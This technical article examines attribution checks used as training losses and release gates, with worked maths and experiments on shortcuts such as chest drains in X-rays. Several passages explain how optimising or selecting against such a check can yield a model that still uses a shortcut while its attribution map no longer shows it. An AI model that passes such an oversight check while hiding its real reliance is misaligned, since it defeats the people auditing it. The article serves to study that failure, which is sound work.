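# Attribution Checks as Training Targets and Release Criteria: Do They Still Measure What a Model Uses?

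## What an attribution check measures and how it is used

An attribution check tests whether a machine-learning model bases its output on the parts of the input that matter for the task. The tester computes a map of which parts drove the output and compares it with a person's marking of which parts should have, producing a score or a pass/fail result. Researchers can run this comparison on a finished model to look for faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Since 2017, some have also included it in the training objective, and it can serve as a condition for accepting a model. These last two uses raise the question of whether the score is still informative once someone has optimised for it.

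A classifier learns from labelled examples, and any feature that predicts the label can lower its training error, including features that nobody meant it to use. Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is a well-documented case. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, audited a neural network for chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, and then labelled the test images for drains; 80% of the pneumothoraces had one. The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect). The AUROC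 was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. A drain means that somebody has already found and treated the collapse, so the model performed worse on untreated patients, whose lives are at risk.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, reproduced the fault under controlled conditions. In their training images, three-quarters of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, and three-quarters of the patients without one had no drain. A standard network then reached an AUROC of 0.995 on test images of patients who had both a drain and a pneumothorax or neither, but only 0.23 on images of patients who had just one of the two. An AUROC of 0.23 means that, in more than three pairs out of four, the network gave a higher score to the patient with only a drain than to the patient with only a pneumothorax.

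A feature of this kind, which predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task, is called a *shortcut*. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists others, including pen marks in pictures of skin lesions and the patient's position in images used to detect COVID-19. An *attribution* is a score for how much a part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to the output. Drawn over an image, these scores form a saliency map. A *mask*, such as a radiologist's outline of the collapsed area, marks which parts of the input are relevant or irrelevant to the task. An *attribution check* is any procedure that compares attributions with a mask. For the network that depends on the drain, the saliency map should highlight the drain, which lies outside the mask, so the check should return a poor score.

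### Attribution methods

The outcome of a check depends on the attribution method it uses, and methods differ in what they count as a contribution. Let f(x) be the score that a model gives to some class, and let xᵢ be one part of the input x. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1, is enough to distinguish several of the methods. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses this function for a similar purpose.

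The *input gradient*, φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes by a tiny amount. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, which training already performs, so it takes little enough compute to repeat at every training step. In the example, the gradient is 1 for both inputs.

*Gradient times input*, φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, multiplies the gradient by the value of the input. The attributions add up to the output if f is linear, but otherwise they may not. In this example, they are 1 and 1, which add up to 2, while the output is 1. A black pixel with value 0 gets an attribution of 0, no matter how strongly the model responds to its being black.

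*Integrated gradients* repair the sum. The method starts from a baseline x′ that stands for an absent input, typically a black image, moves in a straight line to x, and accumulates the gradient on the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions then add up exactly to f(x) − f(x′). From the baseline (0, 0), each input in the example gets ½. From (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second changes along the path. Both results are correct for their baselines, so an attribution map means little unless the reader knows which baseline was used to represent absent inputs.

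*Occlusion* replaces a patch p of the input with a neutral value and records the drop in the output, φₚ = f(x) − f(x without p). In the example, setting either input to 0 takes the output to 0, so each input gets an attribution of 1. Occlusion comes closest to what people ordinarily mean when they say that a model uses something. Its weakness is that the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. When a grey square covers part of an X-ray, the drop may come more from the oddity of the square than from the loss of what it covers.

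*LIME* and *SHAP* vary many parts in combination. LIME runs the model on altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies nearest the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which is the change in output when part i is added, averaged over every order in which the parts can be added one at a time. In the example, whichever input is added first changes nothing and the other produces the whole output, so each input's attribution is ½. An exact calculation with d parts can require 2ᵈ combinations, so SHAP software has to approximate for images.

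*Grad-CAM* uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, where each channel Aᵏ is a small grid of activations. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel and averages it over the grid to get a weight αₖ. It then sums the weighted channels and keeps the positive part, max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ). The resulting map is enlarged to the size of the image and is smooth and coarse.

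A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, computes *attention* weights as part of every prediction, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. The weights set how much each position in the input draws on every other. People often read them as attributions, either from a single layer or multiplied through all the layers ("attention rollout"). Sarpong and Commey recall the main objection, that a different set of attention weights can yield nearly the same prediction.

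These differences also appear on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A method can also attribute a prediction to concepts inside a network instead of pixels or words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model whose output scores split into contributions from named concepts plus a remainder.

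### Scoring a map against a mask

The most direct score is *attribution mass*, the share of the total that falls inside the marked region:

attribution mass = (sum of φᵢ inside the mask) / (sum of φᵢ over the whole input)

The formula needs non-negative values, so the tester squares the attributions, takes their absolute values or drops the negative ones, which can lose evidence against the class. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) pairs attribution mass with a rank score, which for a mask of K pixels is the fraction of the K highest-attribution pixels that lie inside the mask. The *pointing game* checks only whether the highest-attribution pixel falls on the object. Always pointing at the centre of the picture does well, because photographers centre their subjects. *Intersection over union* turns the strongest attributions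 into a region and divides the area it shares with the mask by the total area the two cover. A map concentrated on an animal's head scores badly, even if the head is all the classifier needs.

None of these numbers means much without its chance level. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared eleven image models under five attribution methods. Their pneumothorax classifiers reached AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.87, but the rank score never rose above 0.033. The expert masks cover only 1.4% of the image on average, so a random ordering of the pixels would score about 0.014, and the observed values run from slightly below that to a little over twice it. Cedro and Chlebus caution that, with targets so small, slight misplacement can lower the score of a model that does pick up coarse signs of the disease. The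 low scores are consistent with reliance on drains, which the study did not test for, but equally consistent with maps too noisy or too coarse to land on such a thin region.

### Reliance, plausibility and faithfulness

The tester wants to know the model's *reliance* on a feature, which is how much the output would change if the feature changed. Comparing an attribution map with a mask measures *plausibility*, the agreement between the map and what people marked. Inferring reliance from plausibility requires *faithfulness*, the agreement between the map and what the model uses.

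A hypothetical classifier gives 0.9 to every X-ray with a drain and 0.1 to every X-ray without one, whatever the state of the lung. A second network, trained on radiologists' outlines, shades the collapsed area, and the hospital displays this shading as the explanation. For a patient with a collapsed lung and a drain, the diagnosis is right and the shading lies wholly inside the mask, so attribution mass is 1. Erasing the drain from the image lowers the score to 0.1, while erasing the signs of collapse leaves it at 0.9. The classifier relies only on the drain, so the map is plausible but unfaithful, and the next patient with an untreated collapse, and therefore no drain, will score 0.1. A faithful map would have highlighted the drain, and the classifier would correctly have failed the check.

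Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe the same arrangement for text, with a component that learns to write explanations from human examples. They argue that human labels cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. In their view, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, for instance when a judge mistakes it for the real reason a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend.

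A score against a mask thus depends on two unknowns, what the model relies on and how faithful the attribution method is, and one can infer either only by assuming something about the other. To grade attribution methods, Arras and colleagues controlled what the model could rely on. They used computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes on a plain grey surface, with questions about particular objects, so that the background held no information. They warn that one cannot judge a method this way on ordinary photographs, because a classifier may recognise a cow by the grass around it. Someone running an attribution check makes the opposite inference, assuming that the method is faithful and drawing a conclusion about the model.

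Madsen and colleagues make that assumption testable. They define the attribution of an input part as the change in the output when a baseline representing absence replaces that part. Faithfulness requires that the attributions predict the effects of such replacements within a stated tolerance, and that training has prepared the model for inputs altered in this way. The input gradient starts at a disadvantage by this standard because it measures the response to an infinitesimal change, while the person asking usually wants to know what would happen if the drain were absent.

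### Diagnosis, training loss and release gate

Cedro and Chlebus used their scores for diagnosis, computing the maps only after they had trained the models to classify well. A developer can also add the check to the training loss, so that attribution on irrelevant parts raises the loss. Ross (2018) penalises input gradients in this way in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, which explicitly assumes that explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour. The check can also serve as a *release gate*, a test that a model must pass before acceptance or deployment. Cedro and Chlebus come close to proposing this when they recommend assessing explanations during model selection for safety-sensitive uses.

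Using the check as a training loss or release criterion exposes it to Goodhart's law, the usual short form of which is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it to control something.

When an attribution check is used as a penalty in the training loss, the penalty depends only on the attribution map. The attribution on the drain can shrink because the output stops depending on the drain, or because the output still depends on it in a way that the attribution method does not register. Both reduce the penalty equally, but the drain helps to predict the training labels, so ignoring it lowers accuracy on them. Kina and Petersen's results indicate roughly how much. When they recalibrated their network's scores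 separately for patients with and without a drain, AUROC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 where drain and disease conflict, but fell from 0.995 to 0.73 where the two agree, as they do in three-quarters of the training images. The combined loss therefore favours a network that still uses the drain but no longer shows it on the map, if the network can achieve this. Experiments are needed to establish whether training finds that solution.

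A release gate influences models through selection. Suppose a team trains twenty versions of a model and submits the one with the highest attribution mass. Each version's score reflects its reliance on the marked region plus the attribution method's error on that version, so choosing the highest score favours versions whose errors raise it. A team that fails the gate, adjusts the training and tries again is selecting in the same way, but more slowly, even if nobody intends to game the test.

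Diagnosing a finished model avoids this problem. The attribution map may still be wrong, but training did not push its errors towards a pass. This holds only if the result isn't used in further development. A developer who retrains the model until the map looks right is using the check as a release criterion.

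## How a penalty on attributions enters training

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced the attribution penalty that later papers usually use as a baseline. The penalty uses the input gradient as its attribution method, and its mask marks the irrelevant inputs, such as the pixels that show a chest drain.

### The 2017 loss, term by term

Take N training examples with K possible classes. The model has parameters θ and gives class k of example n the probability ŷₙₖ. The label yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The mask Aₙⱼ is 1 if input value j is irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

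L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It is 0.1 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the model gives it 0.1. The middle term is the attribution penalty. It adds to the loss the squared gradient of the summed log-probabilities with respect to each input value marked by the mask. If the mask covers the drain, this term is large whenever a slight change in the brightness of the drain pixels would shift the predictions. The last term is weight decay, which keeps the parameters small and does not involve the mask.

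The logarithm matters in practice, as a two-class network shows. Suppose the network computes a score z and converts it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for the first class. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂xⱼ, while the gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is (1 − 2p) · ∂z/∂xⱼ. At p = 0.99, p(1 − p) is about 0.01 and 1 − 2p is −0.98. A penalty on the plain probability would therefore almost vanish on confident predictions, however strongly z depended on the drain. Ross and colleagues report that log-probabilities worked best in practice, and that summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone. The penalty on the sum still vanishes at p = 0.5, where 1 − 2p is zero.

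The penalty shrinks gradients on irrelevant inputs and leaves gradients on relevant inputs alone. Ross and colleagues considered enlarging the gradients on relevant inputs instead, but these have no obvious target value. A clear case of collapsed lung stays clear if one pixel changes slightly, so the gradient there should be small, but nobody knows in advance how small. On irrelevant inputs, the target is zero. However, the penalty doesn't specify what the model should use instead. That depends on the cross-entropy loss, which favours any unmarked feature that predicts the label, whether that is the collapsed lung or a second shortcut that the mask missed.

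A mask of zeros switches the penalty off for that example, so images without annotations can stay in the training set. A mask of ones penalises the whole input gradient, an older technique for making a network smoother. Ross later used it to defend against inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a model. Between these extremes, the penalty discourages reliance on a feature without deleting it, which is useful when the annotator may have drawn the mask imprecisely. The developer also doesn't have to choose a replacement for the irrelevant part, as occlusion requires.

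### Why training needs a second derivative

Gradient descent updates the parameters using the derivative of the loss with respect to θ. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to x, so training needs the mixed second derivative ∂²/∂θ∂x. A network with one hidden unit shows the effect. Let z = v · max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where x₁ is the lung and x₂ is the drain. While the unit is active, ∂z/∂x₂ = vw₂. The penalty (vw₂)² has derivative 2v²w₂ with respect to w₂ and 2vw₂² with respect to v. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking w₂, which disconnects the drain, or by shrinking v, which also weakens the response to the lung. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) observed such a side effect on images that paired a digit with a decoy, where a gradient penalty also dampened the digit's contribution.

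The standard technique, double backpropagation, treats the backward pass that computes the input gradient as an extension of the network and differentiates through it. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) analyses the technique for networks of max(0, ·) units. The gradient changes abruptly when such a unit switches on or off, so the penalty jumps there, but Etmann argues that averaging over batches of examples keeps the jumps from causing much trouble.

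The extra pass takes time and memory. *Interpretations are useful* (2019), which penalises a different attribution called contextual decomposition, counts two forward and two backward passes per step for the 2017 loss. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) offers a substitute that needs less computation. It computes the gradient direction once, holds it fixed, and measures how much the output changes over a small step in that direction, so two ordinary backward passes are enough.

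### Setting the strength

Accuracy on held-out validation data, the usual basis for choosing a setting such as λ₁, would be misleading here. The validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images, so a model that exploits it would score best. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the cross-entropy and the penalty have roughly equal magnitudes. In most of their experiments this meant λ₁ = 1,000, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. Far above that level, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the model does no better than random guessing, because a constant output has zero gradient everywhere and so satisfies any mask perfectly.

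### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on small networks with two hidden layers. Their first task used images of 5 × 5 pixels in which two rules separate the classes equally well. In class 1, the four corner pixels have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row have three different colours; in class 2, neither is true. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule from every random starting point, but it learned the top-row rule when the corners were marked as irrelevant. This change required about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, but only 50 when every training batch included some of them.

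On the same task, the network needed fewer than 100 examples to reach 95% accuracy when the mask marked everything except the corners, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. Part of any gain from an attribution penalty may therefore come simply from the mask's information about where the answer is.

The second test, Decoy MNIST, adds a shortcut to a standard set of handwritten digits. Each image has a 4 × 4 pixel grey square in a random corner. The square's shade encodes the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy matched the 96% that the same network reaches on ordinary digits.

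Ross and colleagues built the Iris-Cancer dataset by joining two unrelated tables. Each of its 100 rows held 4 measurements of an iris flower and 30 of a breast tumour, and either group could predict the label. The network averaged 92% accuracy over 350 random splits of the data, but 81% when the test rows lacked the flower measurements. After training with a penalty on attributions to those measurements, it had almost exactly the same accuracy with and without them.

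In the last two tasks, the evidence for success comes from changing the shortcut itself rather than from an attribution map. Accuracy after randomising the shade or removing the flower measurements shows directly how far the model relied on them. However, the conditions were favourable, because the shortcut occupied its own inputs, the mask covered it exactly, and the remaining inputs were enough for a good classifier. A drain that crosses the collapsed part of a lung is a harder case, because some pixels belong to both.

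### Finding another explanation without a mask

Ross and colleagues also describe a procedure for when nobody knows which features are shortcuts. The developer trains a model normally and computes its input gradients. For each example, the developer masks as irrelevant every input value whose gradient is at least a set fraction, often 0.67, of the largest one. The next model is trained with that mask and must use other features. The developer adds the input values with the largest gradients in that model to the mask and repeats the process until accuracy falls or the gradient maps stop changing. An expert then chooses among the models.

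On the colour task, the models from the first two rounds learned the two rules, and the third round produced noisy gradients and low accuracy. On Iris-Cancer, the first model relied heavily on the flowers, while later ones had lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, one more round restored accuracy to that of the ordinary task, but by the last round some models were using the grey squares again. The expert chooses among these models by looking at their gradient maps, so the choice, like the penalty, depends on the maps being faithful.

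### Penalising the outside or matching the whole map

In much of the later work, the training loss is a task loss plus a term that compares the model's explanation with one that people supplied. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes this general form. The term can cover the whole attribution map or, as in the 2017 loss, only the attribution outside the relevant region.

*GradMask* (Simpson, Dutil and colleagues, 2019) penalised gradients outside a radiologist's outline of a lesion, using training sets of only 64 or 128 scans. The variant tested penalised the gradient of the difference between the "healthy" and "unhealthy" outputs, because an input that moves both equally does not help to tell them apart. Over 20 random seeds, mean AUROC rose from 0.809 to 0.836 for the liver, from 0.776 to 0.783 for pancreatic tumours and from 0.864 to 0.877 for the heart, but fell from 0.826 to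 0.798 for brain tumours. The fall is the clearest of the four changes relative to the spread between seeds. None of these datasets contained a planted shortcut, so the scores cannot show whether the penalty stopped the models from using one.

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compares four losses on two large collections of photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. The first is the squared penalty on attribution outside the box, which the paper extends from gradients to other attribution methods. The paper also proposes the Energy loss, which is the negative of attribution mass. The L1 loss is the distance between the attribution map and the mask, and the cross-entropy loss pushes attribution up inside the box. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a fifth loss, the mean attribution outside the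 mask minus the mean inside.

To compare the losses, suppose an image has 16 cells. A box covers 4 of them, and the object fills 2 of those 4. M is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and the attribution a is 1 on the highlighted cells and 0 elsewhere. The last three columns give the loss for three attribution maps, where lower is better.

| Loss | Formula | Map covers the object | Map covers the box | Map covers the image |
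|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty outside | Σ(1 − M)a² | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Energy | −ΣMa / Σa | −1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| L1 | mean distance between M and a | 0.125 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Cross-entropy inside | −(mean of log a in the box) | infinite | 0 | 0 |
| CAMAL | mean outside − mean inside | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |

The squared penalty and the Energy loss do not penalize any map that stays within the box. The other three losses are lower when the map also covers the background inside the box, which is undesirable unless the annotation follows the outline of the object. Cross-entropy inside the box does not penalize a map for covering the whole image. Hundal and colleagues object that the squared penalty does not depend on attribution inside the mask. A blank map would also satisfy it.

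In Rao and colleagues' experiments, the Energy loss gave the best trade-off between classification and attribution mass, and L1 gave the best trade-off between classification and intersection over union. Each loss did best on the measure it most resembles, so these results give no reason to think that either produced the better model. Models with better-placed maps tended to classify somewhat worse. Rao and colleagues point out that the test photographs share the contexts of the training photographs, so a model that ignores context loses useful information.

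They therefore also used Waterbirds-100, a set of composite pictures in which every waterbird in training appears on water and every landbird on land, while the test pictures mix them. The main measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of class and shortcut that the model handles worst, here waterbirds on land. With boxes for 1% of the training images, it rose from 43.4% to 56.1% under the Energy loss and to 51.1% under L1. When the task was instead to recognise the background, with the bird marked as irrelevant, the Energy loss raised it from 56.6% to 62.8%. As with Decoy MNIST, predictions improved on images where the shortcut had changed. The improvement is far from complete, since guessing between two classes would get 50%.

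### Which attribution method to train on

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, applied the same kind of penalty to different attribution methods. Almost all of them worked on their version of Decoy MNIST, where test accuracy was 78.9% without a penalty, 98.8% with a gradient penalty and 97.4% with a Grad-CAM penalty. Results differed more on a harder version with pictures of clothing. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 89.4% with gradients but only to 78.6% with Grad-CAM. HINT, which rewards attribution on the relevant region, left it at 58.2%, so rewarding that region does not by itself stop a model from using an irrelevant one. On a collection of skin images, none of the penalties improved accuracy.

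Grad-CAM is nonetheless popular because its maps are specific to a class and come from a late layer. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, used it for chest X-rays that may show several of 14 abnormalities at once. They computed a separate map for each abnormality present. The penalty is the share of a map's strong attribution that falls outside the boxes for its abnormality, even if it falls inside the boxes for another. Because Grad-CAM's channel weights are themselves gradients, training on this penalty again involves a second derivative. Faruqui and Dubey kept the second derivative for their convolutional network but treated the weights as constants for their three transformers.

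Attribution mass increased from 0.140 to 0.625 in the convolutional network, and from 0.052–0.095 to 0.403–0.570 in the transformers. Classification hardly changed by comparison. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall over all the abnormalities, went from 0.690 to 0.692 in the convolutional network and changed by between −0.014 and +0.037 in the transformers. The weakest penalty tested produced most of the improvement in the maps. Faruqui and Dubey ran each configuration only once and used the same Grad-CAM maps for training and measurement, so they claim only that those maps are better aligned. A large change in the maps with little change in the predictions could mean that the model switched to equally good evidence, or that the penalty mainly changed the maps and not the evidence the model uses.

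In transformers, attention is another possible target. *Co-Annotator* (2026), which describes a system for an eye disease, compares attention rollout with a map of where experts looked, using cross-entropy over a grid of 32 × 32 patches. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) fine-tuned the attention weights of an image transformer on maps of human gaze and compared the result with a control that used shuffled maps. The transformer's agreement with human gaze improved on five measures, but an equivalent procedure reduced both agreement and classification performance in a convolutional network. For text, *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) aligns integrated gradients with a reference score for each word.

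Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, train on the results of a search. They divide an image into 50 regions and look for a small set S that supports the prediction, scoring each candidate set as

F(S) = p(y | only S visible) + 1 − p(y | everything except S visible)

The search adds one region at a time, always the one that raises F most, and stops after 10 regions or once the visible part alone gives a confidence above 0.8. If the first region lies outside the mask, its score F becomes a penalty. A second penalty covers each later region outside the mask, in proportion to how much it adds to F. Regions that contribute little therefore receive little or no penalty, whereas the 2017 loss penalizes every marked pixel. The search is not differentiable, so training holds its result fixed and differentiates only the model's outputs on the partly hidden images, which requires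 no derivative with respect to the input. To save time, training applies the penalties only at every tenth step, and only to images that the model already classifies correctly and with confidence.

On Saliency-Bench, a set of annotated photographs, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 65.4% for CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, from 53.8% to 58.1% for a vision transformer, and from 41.2% to 55.9% for a convolutional network. On the larger ImageNet-S, it rose by 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points. Pointing game scores for maps from the same search also improved in all six cases. However, with the vision transformer on ImageNet-S, two penalties on gradient-based maps gave the highest pointing scores, 91.0% and 91.3% against 87.7% for the search-based penalty, but reduced accuracy by eight to nine points.

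Chen and colleagues included a control that most papers in this area lack. They trained other models with the same masks but no attribution loss, using the masks only to blank out or swap backgrounds. These models averaged 67.6% and 67.4% over the six comparisons, against 68.6% for the attribution penalty, and the better of the two controls beat the penalty in three of the six. On the convolutional network, where the gain on Saliency-Bench looked most impressive, every method that used the masks reached about 55% or 56%. Most of that improvement evidently comes from having the masks, however training uses them. Chen and colleagues also recomputed the Saliency-Bench maps with two kinds of attribution method that training had not used, and the pointing score improved over ordinary fine-tuning in five of six combinations.

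They then tried the penalty on an agent that reads phone screenshots and taps the screen. Correct taps rose from 84.6% to 89.2%, compared with 87.7% for a model trained with reinforcement learning to tap correctly. Each result comes from a single training run. All the percentages are multiples of 1/65, which suggests that there were 65 test tasks and that the penalty's gain was three taps. Reinforcement learning improved the tapping while the pointing score fell from 81.5% to 76.9%, so an agent can get better at its task as its attribution map moves away from the mask.

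### Masks, boxes and training without annotations

Exact outlines are expensive, especially when only a radiologist can draw them. Boxes are cheaper but include some background. Faruqui and Dubey therefore do not require the map to fill the box, because that would teach the model to spread its evidence over healthy tissue. Rao and colleagues found that the Energy loss tolerated boxes enlarged by up to 50%, while results with L1 became markedly worse. They also needed few boxes. With 25 annotated photographs (1% of one training set), attribution mass rose by up to 23 percentage points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points.

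Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, use no human annotations. They run a similar search on an image, transform the image, for example by flipping it, and train the model so that the same search would pick the corresponding regions in the same order. On a vision transformer, the overlap between maps before and after flipping rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell from 93.6% to 93.3%. Avoiding second derivatives also reduced memory use to 38.9 gigabytes, against 64.2 for an earlier consistency method based on gradient maps. But the consistency requirement doesn't ensure that the evidence is relevant, because a classifier that relies on the chest drain in both the original and the flipped X-ray satisfies it completely.

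### The assumption behind the penalty

The penalty is based on the assumption that constraining faithful explanations also constrains behaviour. Ross and colleagues regard input gradients as necessarily faithful because a gradient is the exact first-order description of the model near a given input. But a gradient close to zero at the training images shows only that small changes to the drain in those images barely affect the output. The output could still depend on the drain when the changes are larger or the images are new.

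The gradients also have to be faithful for the trained model. Evidence that an attribution method is faithful usually comes from models trained without regard to their attribution maps, and it may not apply to a model that was rewarded during training for producing an acceptable map.

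## Why a small gradient does not show that a region is unused

An input gradient measures how the output responds to an infinitesimal change in the input, but a model's reliance on a region depends on how the output responds to a real change, such as removing a chest drain from the image. In a linear model the two agree because the slope is the same everywhere. The 2017 penalty depends only on the slope at training images, and in a neural network that slope can be close to zero even if the output changes greatly a short distance away.

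### A saturated hidden unit

Suppose a shortcut s is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and a hidden unit outputs tanh(ks). The tanh function rises from −1 to +1 and flattens at both ends. The weight k sets how steep the middle is. The gradient with respect to s is k(1 − tanh²(ks)), and flipping s changes the unit's output by 2 tanh(k).

| Measure | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient at s = ±1 | 0.18 | 0.0000008 |
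| Integrated gradients from s = 0 to s = 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Change in output when s flips | 1.52 | 2.00 |

When k rises from 1 to 5, the squared gradient falls by a factor of more than 200,000, while the effect of flipping the shortcut grows by about a third. This happens because the training examples all lie at +1 or −1, where the curve is flat, and none lie around 0, where it is steep.

A flip test catches this because it changes s and runs the model again instead of using a gradient. Integrated gradients catch it because the path from the baseline to the input crosses the steep part. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method partly to deal with flat regions. Its example is 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays constant. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, yet x accounts for the whole output. The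 problem therefore also occurs in networks built from the common max(0, ·) units.

Software approximates the integral, typically with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. With k = 100 and 20 evaluations at the midpoints of equal steps, the tanh example would give about 0.13 instead of 1.00, because almost all the rise happens within the first few hundredths of the path. Comparing the sum of the attributions with the actual change in output reveals the error.

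The saturation in this example has to sit in a hidden unit. If the network's score is z = v · tanh(ks) and p is the resulting probability, the 2017 loss penalises the square of

(1 − 2p) · v · k(1 − tanh²(ks))

Using log-probabilities keeps the first factor away from zero when the prediction is confident, so saturation of the final softmax does not hide the shortcut. The last factor comes from inside the network and can still be close to zero.

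Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary. They treat this as a weakness in explaining predictions, but argue that gradients are still the right quantity for constraining the boundary. That argument works if some training examples lie near the boundary. Here the boundary is at s = 0, and every example is one unit away from it.

The penalty can even favour the saturated unit. Suppose s is the only evidence available, and λ₁ = 1,000, the value that Ross and colleagues mostly used. The loss on one example, leaving out weight decay, is then:

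| Network | Cross-entropy | 1,000 × penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 (ignores the shortcut) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| v = 3, k = 1 | 0.097 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| v = 3, k = 5 | 0.049 | 0.006 | 0.055 |

The network that relies most on the shortcut has the lowest loss. Training may not reach it, because the penalty also pushes v towards zero and the result depends on where k starts. For a fixed v, the unit's squared gradient peaks at k ≈ 0.77, so reducing it means raising k if it starts above that value and lowering k if it starts below. In a real network, the lung also provides evidence, so ignoring the drain increases the loss less than in this example.

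### Redundant parts of a shortcut

A flip test can also fail if it changes too little. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network that effectively computes min(1, x₁ + x₂). At (1, 1), both gradients are zero. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, and only setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. A long chest drain could behave the same way, because a model can still recognise it from the visible part when a grey square covers the rest. A test of reliance therefore has to remove the whole shortcut at once.

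Multiplying the gradient by the input still gives zero. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) give each input ½. Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, replaces gradients with differences from a reference input and passes these back through the network, so it also gives saturated inputs a nonzero attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

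### Flat at every training point

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* demonstrates the problem on a trained network. The network classified points in a plane, where the vertical coordinate was the shortcut and the loss penalised the gradient in that direction. Without weight decay, the decision boundary ran almost vertically near each training point, as the penalty requires, but it curved between the points, so the predictions still depended on the vertical coordinate. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

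The paper supports this with a theorem about Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over smooth functions. The theorem considers such a function fitted to the data, with a slope of exactly zero in the shortcut direction at every training point. When the shortcut then shifts by δ, the output changes by at least an amount proportional to δ · E[1/θ²], where θ is the distance over which the function typically varies. This bound is small only when θ is large, which means the function is very smooth. Developers usually make neural networks smooth through weight decay, which also weakens the response to relevant features.

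### Penalising changes in the output

The proposal in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* is to change the masked features during training and require the prediction to stay correct. With m equal to 1 on irrelevant features and 0 elsewhere, the loss is

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + m ⊙ ε), y), where each |εⱼ| ≤ κ

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, ⊙ multiplies element by element, and κ limits how far each masked value may move. In the tanh example with k = 5, moving s from 1 to 0.5 changes the unit's output only from 1.00 to 0.99, so κ = 0.5 would miss the dependence. With κ = 2, the range includes a complete flip of s from 1 to −1.

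Finding the worst change exactly is usually infeasible, so the paper tries three substitutes. The first averages the loss over random noise in the masked region. The second searches for a harmful change by repeated gradient steps. The third, interval bound propagation, starts with the full range allowed for each masked input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. Training then uses the worst case in that range.

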